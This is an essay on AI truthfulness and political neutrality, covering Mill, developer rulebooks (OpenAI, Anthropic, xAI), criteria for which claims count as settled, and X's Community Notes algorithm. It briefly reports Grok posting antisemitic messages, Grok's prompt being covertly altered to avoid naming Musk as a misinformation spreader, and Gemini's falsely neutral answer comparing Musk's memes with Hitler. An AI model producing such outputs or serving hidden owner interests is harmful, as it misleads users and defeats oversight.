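In principle, honesty objectives and calibration on forecasts give an outside judge the least power. A fact-checking filter gives more power to whoever chose its sources. Users can still disagree if the filter shows the disputed claim next to the evidence against it, which meets Mill's condition, but not if it deletes the claim before anyone sees it. Misinformation refusal is closest to what Mill opposed, because the model won't help anyone make the case that might show the policy is wrong.

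Even a refusal is much milder than the persecution Mill had in mind. A user whose chatbot won't write an essay against a wage rise can write it herself or use another chatbot. But Mill thought society could suppress opinion as well as governments could. He wrote that in the England of his day, social stigma was more effective than legal penalties because it led people to hide their opinions. He would probably have worried about a chatbot that refused millions of people whenever they raised a topic.

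Mill's condition is also hard to meet inside a trained model. A reader who disagrees with an encyclopedia can look up its sources and write to the editors. Arguing with a chatbot may persuade it, but normally only for that conversation, and the next user gets the original answer. To keep labels open to challenge, a developer would need to publish the disputed ones with reasons, accept objections from outside and retrain the model when an objection succeeds.

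### Are models speakers or referees?

The marketplace argument assumes many speakers and an audience that judges between them. A few models that answer hundreds of millions of people resemble speakers in some ways. They write text, their developers compete for customers, and nobody has to believe them. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay by a political researcher who studies how Americans perceive slant in AI models, argues that AI companies are closer to authors than to curators because their models generate political content instead of just selecting it. The essay also notes that people treat a model as an adviser and have trouble seeing how it reached its answer.

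A chatbot that gives advice often acts as a referee. A restaurant owner may read an editorial against the minimum wage and a reply to it, then ask a chatbot which is right. If many people ask the same chatbot, one set of training choices influences how they all judge the debate. The chatbot also chooses which studies to mention. Whether a model is a speaker or a referee therefore depends partly on the request. If a user asks for an essay arguing one side, the model adds a voice to the debate. A verdict on which side has the better evidence carries more of the danger that sceptics see in an official judge, even though no law forces anyone to accept it.

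American courts have recognised that private companies can dominate a market of ideas. In *Red Lion* (1969), which upheld the fairness doctrine's right of reply, the Supreme Court objected to monopoly "whether it be by the government itself or a private licensee", as Ingber quotes it. The Court relied on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, a physical limit that does not apply to AI models. The cost of training limits the number of leading models, but in 1974 the Court rejected a similar argument about the cost of newspapers when it struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right of reply in print.

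### Does choice among rival models restore competition?

If the danger is relying on a single model to judge what is true, an obvious remedy is to use several. This helps most when the models make different mistakes. Suppose five models each judge 20% of disputed factual claims wrongly. If their errors are independent, a user who takes the majority verdict will be wrong about 6% of the time. If all five make the same errors because they learned from the same labels, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time, and the user may feel more confident because the models agree.

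So far, rival models have tended to look alike politically. *AI's Political Architecture* describes a survey in which Americans rated the slant of answers that major models available by late summer 2025 gave to contentious questions. They rated every model except Google's Gemini as noticeably left-leaning. The model they rated furthest left was Grok, whose owner, Elon Musk, campaigns against "woke" AI. The survey shows that a model can look politically similar to its rivals even when its owner's politics differ. But it measured perceived slant on questions without clear right answers, so it can't show that the models shared factual errors.

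The history of newspapers suggests that competition can encourage either partisanship or neutrality. The same essay cites research by the economists Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, who found that almost 90% of American urban dailies covering politics in 1870 advertised a link to a party. In the twentieth century, as printing became cheaper and journalism more professional, papers also began to compete on neutral facts. There is some demand for neutral AI too, since Democrats, Republicans and independents in the survey all rated answers higher in quality when they saw them as unslanted.

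Users also need to know what they are choosing between. Goldman and Cox mention an economic result in which competition pushes sellers to reveal their products' defects, because buyers assume the worst about a seller who stays silent. The result holds only if buyers can verify what sellers disclose and someone punishes lying. Developers mostly measure the political slant of their own models, so neither condition holds very well. *AI's Political Architecture* recommends that independent bodies evaluate how clearly each developer explains its choices, without enforcing one view of what counts as evidence. (Its author advises Meta, which makes AI models, on unrelated matters.) This fits the sceptics' concern, because certifying disclosure gives a body less power over opinion than certifying truth would.

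### Two routes to the sceptical conclusion

Some sceptics are free-speech advocates who want fewer rules about truth, especially from government. Truth on the Market's *The Marketplace of Ideas* (2023), a post on a law-and-economics blog, argues that social-media companies may set misinformation policies that the government may not. A company with a bad policy can lose users to competitors, while a government rule would bind everyone. The post concedes that truth often loses in the marketplace of ideas but maintains that government failure is worse. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, also calls the marketplace metaphor incomplete, but holds that open discussion is more likely than restricted discussion to lead people away from error.

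These advocates can oppose a government definition of truth and still accept that a company may train its chatbot as it likes. Their position is strongest when users can easily switch to a chatbot with different rules. It is weaker if every leading developer buys labels from the same few suppliers, because users who switched would still get a chatbot trained on those suppliers' judgments.

Other sceptics want developers to do more. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that nobody can achieve it fully. They say neutrality itself rests on values that not everyone shares, such as tolerance. Moderates also hold a political position, and staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger. They also argue that nobody can confirm that a rule has neutral aims, because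 intentions are hidden, or neutral effects, because consequences are uncertain. People with opinions produce and select the training data. Even a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a single answer.

These arguments differ in how much they prove about truthfulness. The point about moderates applies to policies, since a compromise between a $10 and a $20 minimum wage is itself a policy, but not to probabilities, since a 70% estimate of the chance of job losses isn't meant as a midpoint between two parties. The points about data and random variation show that neutrality is hard to achieve with current methods, not that it is impossible. The argument about hidden intentions is a bigger problem for anyone who defends a filter by its neutral aim, because outsiders can examine only the procedure and the results.

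Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should aim to approximate political neutrality, and they describe eight ways to do so. The table applies each one to a user's question about whether to support a higher minimum wage.

| Technique | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users lose useful information |
| Avoidance | The model explains what a minimum wage is | The answer may frustrate users or hint at a position |
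| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents every reasonable position | Somebody must decide which positions are reasonable |
| Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels the answer as slanted | A labelled slant can still persuade |
| Uniform neutrality | Every user gets the same kind of answer | The shared answer may be slanted |
| Reflective neutrality | The model matches the user's politics | It may reinforce what users already believe |
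| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | Users may be swayed even if they know about them |
| Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leanings coexist | Users may face contradictions and less safe models |

Reflective neutrality conflicts with honesty if a developer extends it to facts, because an honest model gives every user the same estimate.

Neutrality through diversity also needs a better definition. Fisher and colleagues define it as the variance of the models' answers exceeding some threshold. Suppose we score slant from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). Four models at −3, −1, 1 and 3 have a variance of 5, but so do four models at −7, −5, −3 and −1, all of them on the left. The variance depends only on how far the models are from each other, so a group that leans left as a whole can still meet the threshold. It also doesn't account for accuracy,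 so a developer could increase it by releasing a model that gave false answers with a different slant.

The researchers' own experiment illustrates the sceptical point. To grade four models of the time, they had to decide how each kind of question should be answered, and they call these decisions subjective. They decided that statements based on the UN's declaration of human rights deserved a direct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints on 68.8% of these statements and avoided another 16.7%, so most of its answers went against their choice. Someone who regards some of those rights as politically contested might have graded the same answers as correct. GPT-4o, one of the models under test, did the initial sorting of answers, and human checkers agreed with 75% of a sample of its labels.

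### Declining to judge also favours someone

Defenders of truth labels can reply that if no judge is neutral, doing without one isn't neutral either. In the earlier example, a filter correctly flagged 10 false claims by supporters of a wage rise and 30 by opponents. Switching it off lets all 40 through, so opponents gain as much from its removal as they lost from its use. Ingber's argument about established interests and Fisher's argument about silence both lead to the conclusion that whoever is already ahead gains when nobody intervenes.

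The reply is stronger against a chatbot, because a government can stay out of a debate, but a model that receives a question has to produce something. Repeating what is most common in its training text favours whoever wrote the most, and presenting both sides as equals favours the side with the weaker evidence. *AI's Political Architecture* describes a case from February 2024 in which a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweeting of memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and Gemini left the decision to each individual. Few people would call that answer neutral, and Google quickly fixed it.

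Sceptics can still argue that wrongly suppressing a claim is harder to correct than wrongly leaving it standing, because critics can keep arguing against a claim that stands, while supporters of a suppressed claim may lose the chance to show that they were right. This supports showing a disputed claim alongside the evidence against it rather than deleting it, and keeping labels open to appeal. The difference matters less when people must act before the argument can be settled. Someone who turns up to vote on the wrong day can't use a later correction, so even a committed sceptic has reason to want the model to state the official date and reject any other.

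## The view that the answer depends on the kind of claim

People who hold this view want a model to treat different kinds of claim differently. It should state settled facts plainly. Even people who distrust every judge of truth can agree that a model should state the date of an election, because anyone can look it up. Most political questions are less simple. Where informed people still disagree about the facts, the model should describe the disagreement and the evidence on each side. On questions of value, it should present the main positions fairly without choosing one.

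The sorting applies to individual claims rather than whole topics, because most topics include claims of all three kinds. For example, a model that treated every claim about the minimum wage as contested would hedge even when stating the current rate.

### One question, sentence by sentence

Suppose a user asks whether Congress should raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. A useful answer might begin with the current rate, which has been $7.25 since July 2009. Both sides accept that figure because it is written in the law.

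The effect of a higher minimum wage on jobs is contested. In July 2019 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a non-partisan agency that prepares estimates for Congress, analysed a plan to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour by 2025. Its median estimate was that 1.3 million workers would become jobless, with a two-thirds chance that the number would be between about zero and 3.7 million. In 2021 the CBO estimated an average loss of 1.4 million jobs under a similar plan.

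Academic economists disagree too. Cengiz, Dube and colleagues (2019) studied 138 state-level minimum wage increases and found that the number of low-paid jobs barely changed over the next five years. Neumark and Shirley (2022) reviewed the American research and found that about 79% of the studies' preferred estimates showed employment falling. In 2015 the University of Chicago asked a panel of leading economists whether a $15 federal minimum would substantially reduce low-wage employment. Of the panel, 26% agreed, 24% disagreed and 38% were uncertain.

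Whether to raise the wage also depends on values. The CBO estimated in 2019 that the $15 plan would raise the pay of 17 million workers and, at its median estimate, leave about 1.3 million jobless. People who accept both numbers could still disagree about the plan, and more research on employment would not settle the disagreement, because some care most about the workers who would lose their jobs and others about the much larger group who would earn more.

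The table sorts some sentences that might appear in an answer.

| Sentence | Kind of claim | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour. | Settled | State it |
| The CBO's median estimate in 2019 was 1.3 million jobs lost. | Settled | State it and give the range |
| A $15 minimum wage would destroy 1.3 million jobs. | Contested | Present it as an estimate and mention studies that disagree |
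| A $15 minimum wage would cost no jobs. | Contested | Say that some evidence supports it, but the CBO's median estimate does not |
| Higher pay for millions is worth some lost jobs. | Value | Attribute it to supporters and give the opponents' answer |
| $7.25 is a starvation wage. | Fact and value mixed | Separate what the wage buys from whether that is acceptable |

A model can report the CBO's estimate without endorsing it, because it is clear what the CBO estimated even though the real number of lost jobs is uncertain. The model could still cherry-pick from the CBO's range by saying only that "the plan could cost 3.7 million jobs" or only that "the plan might cost no jobs." For this reason, Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, would judge an answer not only by its accuracy but also by whether equal shares of each side approve of it.

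### When a question counts as controversial

Teachers face the same sorting problem when they decide which questions to present as open, and philosophers of education have proposed several tests. Under the behavioural criterion, a question is controversial if people disagree about it. In *Controversial Issues and the Curriculum* (1981), Robert Dearden preferred what philosophers now call the epistemic criterion, under which a question is controversial only if people can hold contrary views on it without being unreasonable.

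Dearden objected that, under the behavioural criterion, people could make the shape of the Earth controversial just by denying that it is round. Michael Hand developed the case for the epistemic criterion in *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008). He argues that education should above all equip pupils to think rationally, which means believing what the evidence and arguments support. A teacher who presents a question as open when the evidence has settled it misleads pupils about the evidence, and so works against that aim.

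The behavioural criterion is practical because a developer could apply it with an opinion poll, without judging any evidence. But the developer would have to decide how many dissenters make a controversy and where to poll. If it polled each place separately, its chatbot could tell users in Denmark that a claim is settled and users in Texas that it is open, which conflicts with giving every user the same honest estimate.

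The two criteria lead to very different answers on vaccines, election fraud and climate change.

A developer who followed the behavioural criterion would have the model present two sides on whether childhood vaccines cause autism, because a sizeable minority of Americans suspect a link. Under the epistemic criterion, the model would say that researchers have looked for a link and not found one. For example, a Danish study of 657,461 children found no higher risk of autism among those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Whether schools should require vaccination is partly a question of values, so the model would give the arguments about personal freedom and the protection of other children.

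About a third of Americans have told pollsters that Joe Biden did not legitimately win the 2020 presidential election, which is easily enough disagreement to make the result controversial in the behavioural sense. But the evidence is one-sided. The Associated Press found fewer than 475 potential cases of voter fraud in six closely fought states, where Biden's combined margin was 311,257 votes. Under the epistemic criterion, the model would say that Biden won and that fraud did not change the result. It would have to be equally blunt with Democrats who believe that Russia altered vote counts in 2016, since the Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence of that. How much voter identification laws reduce turnout is a contested empirical question, but whether added security justifies a given loss of turnout is a question of value.

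Claims about climate change also fall into all three kinds. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, called human influence on warming "unequivocal", so a model following the epistemic criterion would state it as fact. The amount of warming is less certain, so the model should give the panel's likely range, which was 2.5 to 4°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. How much people today should pay to protect future generations from warming is a question of value. Under the behavioural criterion, the model would have to treat even the human cause as an open question in any country where enough people doubt it.

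The epistemic criterion gives better answers in these cases, but the number of doubters still matters to how a model should reply. The model can report that a third of Americans doubt the 2020 election result, because that is a fact about opinion, and then explain what the evidence supports on the specific claims those people have probably heard.

Hand's argument only partly supports the middle position, because the epistemic criterion applies to moral questions too. Hand thinks that reason can settle some of them, and has argued that schools should teach that homosexuality is not morally wrong. A model that followed him would sometimes take sides on values. Hand also starts from the purpose of education, but many adults who ask a chatbot about the minimum wage are not looking for moral instruction. A teacher answers to a school and to parents, while a developer can give millions of people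 the same moral verdict without answering to any of them. These differences between chatbots and teachers are a reason for a model to hold back on values even where a teacher might not, but a much weaker reason to hold back on facts, since most people who ask a factual question want to know what the evidence shows.

### How developers write the rule down

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents that guide how they train their models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published the system prompts for its chatbot Grok. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and a company can change it overnight. Changing a principle built in through training takes longer.

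Newsroom America reports that the October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec keeps approaching questions objectively as one of the stronger defaults. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one because it guesses the user would like it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

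The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), explains the default in more detail and sorts questions in a similar way to the one above. On factual questions, the model should rely on evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions such as euthanasia, it should describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental violations of human rights, so the model should say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. This exception applies the epistemic criterion to morals, as Hand would want, but only in extreme cases.

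For topics with several perspectives, OpenAI asks the model to give the strongest argument for each and divide attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". These two criteria can conflict. If a third of the public believes a claim that has almost no evidence, it would get a third of the answer based on acceptance but only a sentence based on evidence. On factual questions, the instruction to emphasise scientific support suggests that evidence should take priority. On moral questions there is no scientific support to measure, so popular views are likely to get more room than unpopular ones, which would have put opponents of slavery at a disadvantage in 1750.

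One of OpenAI's own examples shows how easily different kinds of claim can be confused. A user asks whether taxes on the wealthy should go up. The approved answer says that higher taxes "can generate significant revenue", but that opponents "suggest" they could discourage investment. Economists have evidence on both of these empirical claims, but the model asserts the first in its own voice and attributes the second to opponents. The answer ends by saying, correctly, that the decision involves balancing revenue, economic impact and fairness. A more careful answer would say how much revenue and lost investment economists expect, and how sure they are, before turning to fairness.

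OpenAI wants the model to answer straightforwardly, without "false neutrality", even when a fact offends one side. The model may say that a theory has no factual support, but it should not condemn the theory wholesale or try to talk the user out of it. The facts it gives should stay the same however the user phrases the question. Like Fisher and colleagues, OpenAI regards silence on a polarising topic as taking sides.

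Most of these rules are defaults that OpenAI's customers can change. In another example from the 2025 version, a company instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and when a user asks, the model says it does not believe in the policy. OpenAI admits that the user may not know about the instruction. Under a stricter rule for ChatGPT itself, the model should not let third parties introduce biases that stop users from forming informed opinions.

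Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes closer to a pure epistemic criterion. Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who must serve people across political divides. It asks Claude to give balanced information in neutral wording, and to be reticent mainly on questions where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. This criterion does not depend on how many people hold a view. Where the evidence is clear, Anthropic wants Claude to say so plainly, without false balance, even if some people find it unwelcome.

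Anthropic gives its customers less freedom to override honesty than OpenAI does. Claude should basically never lie to anyone it talks to, whereas OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec let explicit instructions override the default against lying. Both companies let a model write a one-sided essay on request, because readers don't take such an essay as a statement of the model's own views.

xAI's instructions are far shorter and refer more directly to political offence. Fortune (2025) reported that an update in May 2025 warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. Another in July told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they are substantiated. An unofficial copy, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), contains a tighter version from a few days later. Politically incorrect claims now needed empirical evidence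 and not anecdotes, and Grok was to presume bias in X users as well as in the media. If a user demanded a partisan answer to a subjective political question, Grok could ignore the demand and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint".

The demand for evidence is neutral between the parties, but the choice of which claims to encourage is less neutral. People mostly use "politically incorrect" for claims that offend progressives, and xAI's instructions do not similarly encourage well-supported claims that offend conservatives. xAI could reply that a model trained on mainstream text is already reluctant to state claims that offend progressives, and that the instructions correct for this. To support that defence, xAI would have to measure the model's bias with and without the instructions. Anthropic's wording does not need the same defence because it covers any clear fact that anyone finds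 unwelcome.

Written rules are also weak evidence of what a model does, and people can check a published rule for bias only if it is the one the company actually uses. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI concedes its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Grok posted antisemitic messages days after the July 2025 update. xAI blamed a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", but the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this line did not appear in the prompt history xAI had published. Earlier that year, according to PolitiFact, users had discovered that someone had manipulated Grok to avoid naming Musk when asked who spreads misinformation.

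### Who decides what is settled?

The obvious objection is that somebody has to sort the claims, and a biased developer could class one party's claims as settled and its rival's as open. The proposal by Evans and colleagues faced the same objection. Critics can add that developers' documents give little help with borderline claims. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have overdetermined answers, so the model does not learn from them what to do in difficult cases.

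Developers cannot safely rely on official bodies to settle factual claims. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim. A model that took its facts from the agency would have changed its answer, although no new study had overturned the earlier ones. Anthropic's rule that Claude should follow the evidence even when official bodies disagree avoids this problem, but Anthropic's training then determines how Claude interprets the evidence.

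Treating every doubtful case as contested is also unsafe, because it rewards people who manufacture doubt. In 1969 an American tobacco executive wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". An industry or party that can pay for dissent can make almost any question controversial under the behavioural criterion. Paid dissent should not count under the epistemic criterion, but then someone must judge which dissent is reasonable, and that judgment is open to the same objection.

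One good reply from defenders of the middle position is that for many claims it makes little difference where the developer draws the line. Suppose a claim counts as settled when some minimum share of the specialists who express a view agree with it. Of the Chicago economists who took a side on the $15 minimum wage, 52% expected substantially lower employment. Surveys of climate scientists have mostly found that well over 90% accept that humans are warming the planet. With a minimum anywhere from 55% to 90%, the wage claim is contested and the climate claim is settled. Someone who distrusts the developer can check these classifications, as long as the developer publishes the surveys and uses the same minimum for every claim.

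Critics can still dispute the choice of specialists. Many conservatives distrust surveys of academics because American academics lean left, and a survey cannot show whether the respondents' politics influenced their answers. Some questions also don't clearly belong to any profession. For claims about the 2020 election, the best substitute is probably the courts, where judges appointed by presidents of both parties rejected the lawsuits seeking to overturn the result.

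The other reply is that a model does not need a sharp boundary between settled and disputed claims. If a developer makes the model state every claim above 95% confidence as settled and describe everything below as disputed, the model will treat claims at 96% and 94% very differently on nearly identical evidence. An evaluator with a slight bias could move a claim across the line. If the model's wording follows its confidence instead, a two-point error barely changes the answer. This reduces the harm from small sorting errors, but not from large ones. It also works only for factual claims, because there is no outcome against which to check a 70% confidence that the minimum wage *ought* to rise.

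The objection is therefore strongest for claims that combine facts and values. OpenAI's exception for fundamental human rights is easy to apply to slavery, but people disagree about whether abortion or gun ownership is a fundamental right, and a developer who classifies either as one takes a political position. Fisher and colleagues faced the same problem when they decided that statements based on the UN's declaration of human rights deserved direct answers. A developer can keep the list of settled moral questions short and publish it, so that users can at least see which moral positions the model treats as settled. Claims whose status changes over time are also a problem, because a model may keep treating a question as settled after researchers have reopened it.

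## The view that agreement across political sides should decide

Someone who trusts neither developers nor official bodies to say which claims are settled can instead count a claim as settled only when people on opposing political sides accept it. If union organisers and restaurant owners both accept a summary of the research on the minimum wage, its acceptance probably isn't due to either group's politics.

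The largest working example is Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X. X, then called Twitter, launched it in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. Meta, which owns Facebook, has adopted a similar rule. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, people who have disagreed about earlier notes must agree that a new one is helpful before it appears.

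### How the algorithm looks for agreement

An early version of Birdwatch recommended a note if 84% of its ratings were "helpful". Under a rule like that, a side that supplies most of the raters can approve whatever it likes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which researchers call a bridging algorithm. It predicts each rating with the formula

predicted rating = *μ* + *h* + *i* + *f* × *g*.

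A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The first term, *μ*, is a baseline shared by all ratings. The rater's term, *h*, is high for people who call most notes helpful. The note's term, *i*, measures how helpful raters find the note beyond what the other terms explain. The last two numbers, *f* and *g*, represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the viewpoints match and negative when they are opposed.

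The algorithm searches for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. People who usually agree with each other get similar values of *f*. The viewpoint scale therefore reflects whatever division best explains the ratings, which may not be the division between the parties.

According to *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), X displays a note if *i* is at least 0.40. The live system has further rules, but this is the main one.

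Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Ninety of them have a viewpoint of +1 and ten have a viewpoint of −1. The baseline is 0.2 and every rater's own term is zero. All 90 people on the larger side call note A helpful, and all ten on the smaller side call it unhelpful. The formula fits these ratings exactly if

0.2 + *i* + *g* = 1 and 0.2 + *i* − *g* = 0,

which gives *i* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.5. X would not display note A, even though 90% of raters liked it. Note B gets "helpful" from 80% of each side, so *g* = 0 and *i* = 0.6, and X would display it. Fewer people liked note B, but its support came from both sides.

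The algorithm also penalises large values, and in 2022 the penalty on *i* was five times the penalty on the viewpoints. These penalties lower the results for both notes but don't change either verdict. The difference in penalties matters most when only one side has rated a note. If the 90 people on the larger side all call a note helpful and nobody else rates it, *i* and *g* must add up to about 0.8, but any division of that total fits the ratings equally well. With equal penalties, the total penalty would be smallest at 0.4 each, which would put *i* at the threshold for display. With the actual penalties, *i* comes out at about 0.13, so the note stays hidden until people on the other side support it too.

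### Slow, missing and wrong notes

Most notes are not shown publicly. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, examined the system's first four years and found that 8.3% of notes reached "helpful" status, after an average of 26 hours, while 87.7% still needed more ratings.

Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts from early 2026 that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to verify. Only 3.3% of the posts displayed a note, and half of those notes appeared more than 7.3 hours after the first question. Grok typically answered within a minute. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research showing that a note added within 12 hours roughly halves a post's reposts, while one added after 48 hours cuts them by less than 10%.

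AI has made notes easier to write, but people still have to agree on them. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reported that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes shown publicly each day. Since February 2026, AI has also drafted notes when contributors request them, and contributors then rate and refine the drafts, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. Researchers at the think tank R Street (2026) found that AI-written and human-written notes both took a median of about six hours to get a verdict.

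Notes are especially likely to be missing where the sides disagree most. Mohammadi and colleagues cite the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *How X's Community Notes System Falls Short on Misleading Election Claims* (2024), which found that X never showed users 74% of the accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election. In their own data, the post with the most notes was one in which Donald Trump shared a police mugshot with the words "Election Interference". It attracted 90 notes, and X had displayed none of them. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that some researchers think the algorithm can't moderate the most polarised posts, perhaps by design. In the example above, for instance, X would hide note A even if it were completely accurate.

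Agreement can also break down after a note appears. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared, and that this happened more often on posts about politics and health. Organised voting may explain some of these disappearances. CJR's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a note that corrected a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy. The owner of a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote the note down, and about a day later it lost its "helpful" status.

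Some notes are wrong. In October 2025 an AI account proposed a note saying that a video of a large protest in Boston dated from 2017, when the video was new. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them. Raters may also approve wrong or misleading notes. Among the posts that Grok judged true, 1.6% displayed a note calling them misleading, compared with 7.0% of those it judged false. These figures are only a rough guide to the error rate, because Grok makes mistakes too, and over a third of the notes on "true" posts disputed the framing or a detail rather than the main claim.

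A developer who used displayed Community Notes as truth labels would also have no examples of doubted claims that both sides had confirmed. Contributors can write a note saying that a post is accurate, but under its rules X never displays such notes. Wack and Warren counted 2,981 of them on the posts they studied. Grok judged about half of the questioned posts to be true, so people often doubt accurate claims.

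The way X rewards contributors may also make their agreement less informative. Since September 2022, contributors have earned the right to write notes by rating other notes in line with the eventual verdict. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that after the change, the share of raters aligned with the majority rose from 58.4% to 63.1%, and those in the minority moved closer to the centre. Elon Musk bought Twitter during the same period, so the new rule may not be the only cause. But established users moved further than newcomers, which suggests that some people changed how they rated. If contributors try to predict the verdict instead of giving their own opinion, their agreement is weaker evidence about the note. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to consistent raters, even those who consistently disagree with the majority.

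### Approval from both sides as a definition of neutrality

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, apply a similar idea to chatbots. They define a neutral answer as one that achieves "maximum equal approval". They first discard any answer if another has higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. From the remaining answers, they choose the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. Without the first step, an answer that both sides dislike equally would count as neutral.

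The researchers tested the definition on 20 American political issues, including whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. They used ten questions per issue, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts, some neutral and some heavily slanted. Each question had eight answers, for a total of 1,600. Five were ordinary answers, one each from a GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama model. GPT also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph from each side's perspective. The 7,434 participants each gave their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

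The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means a participant agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response".

| Answer | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 |
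| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Every model's ordinary answers except Grok's were more popular with liberals than with conservatives. On average, Grok's were almost equally popular with both sides, but the balanced answer was more popular with both. Grok's answers also slanted in different directions on individual topics, with liberals preferring its answers on abortion and conservatives preferring its answers on deportation.

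The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues. The average gap in approval between the two sides was under 5%, and people's approval of the balanced answer was less than 10% below their approval of an answer that argued for their own side. A developer could therefore offer balanced answers on most topics without losing much goodwill. The main exception was abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the answer included the other side.

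These results concern values, because Stray and colleagues deliberately left out purely factual questions. They asked whether people favour a carbon tax, for example, but not whether the climate is changing. The study shows that opponents can often accept the same description of their disagreement, but not that they would accept the same facts or that the answers they liked were accurate. Participants rated each answer on seven statements about matters such as fairness, bias and trust, but none of the statements was about whether the answer was true.

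### Why approval is not evidence of truth

Both sides can agree on a false claim. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, leading Republicans and Democrats said that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. A procedure that relied on agreement between the parties could easily have treated the claim as settled. Wojcik and colleagues accept that large groups may rate a misleading note as helpful because it fits what they already believe. Because the bridging algorithm only removes errors that divide raters by viewpoint, it can't detect an error that they share.

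One side can also block an accurate note, because the formula has no term for evidence. Suppose a note says that Joe Biden won the 2020 election, and 90% of raters on one side call it helpful but only 20% on the other do. With the same baseline as before, the average of the two sides is 0.55 and the note's own term is 0.35, so X would not display it.

Stray and colleagues acknowledge that approval isn't the same as truth, but argue that people will object to misleading arguments from the other side, which should push answers towards accuracy. This is plausible when an opponent knows enough to spot the error, but a restaurant owner reading a summary of employment research may not be able to tell that it leaves out half the studies. Stray and colleagues call the effect on accuracy a question for future research.

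Their method for choosing which sides to include has the same problem as the behavioural criterion, because they suggest including a position when enough people hold it. If an answer has room for three positions, the method would guarantee a place to any like-minded group containing at least a third of the population. About a third of Americans doubt the 2020 election result, so a developer who extended the method to facts might have to present their view as one of the three. Counting people is much easier to defend for questions of value, because there is no correct answer that the majority could be getting wrong.

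### What politically balanced raters can still do

Defenders of cross-party agreement can answer that its truth labels need to be useful, not perfect. The best evidence comes from studies in which ordinary people judge news. Jennifer Allen and colleagues (2021), whose work Wojcik and colleagues cite, asked Americans to rate the accuracy of 207 news articles from their headlines and opening sentences. The average ratings of small groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans matched professional fact-checkers' ratings about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings matched each other.

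Balance helps when the two sides make opposite mistakes. Suppose a claim is true, and 80% of side A's raters but only 40% of side B's recognise this. On a panel with equal numbers from each side, 60% of members would call the claim true, so the majority would be right. If nine-tenths of the panel came from side B, only 44% would call it true, and the majority would be wrong.

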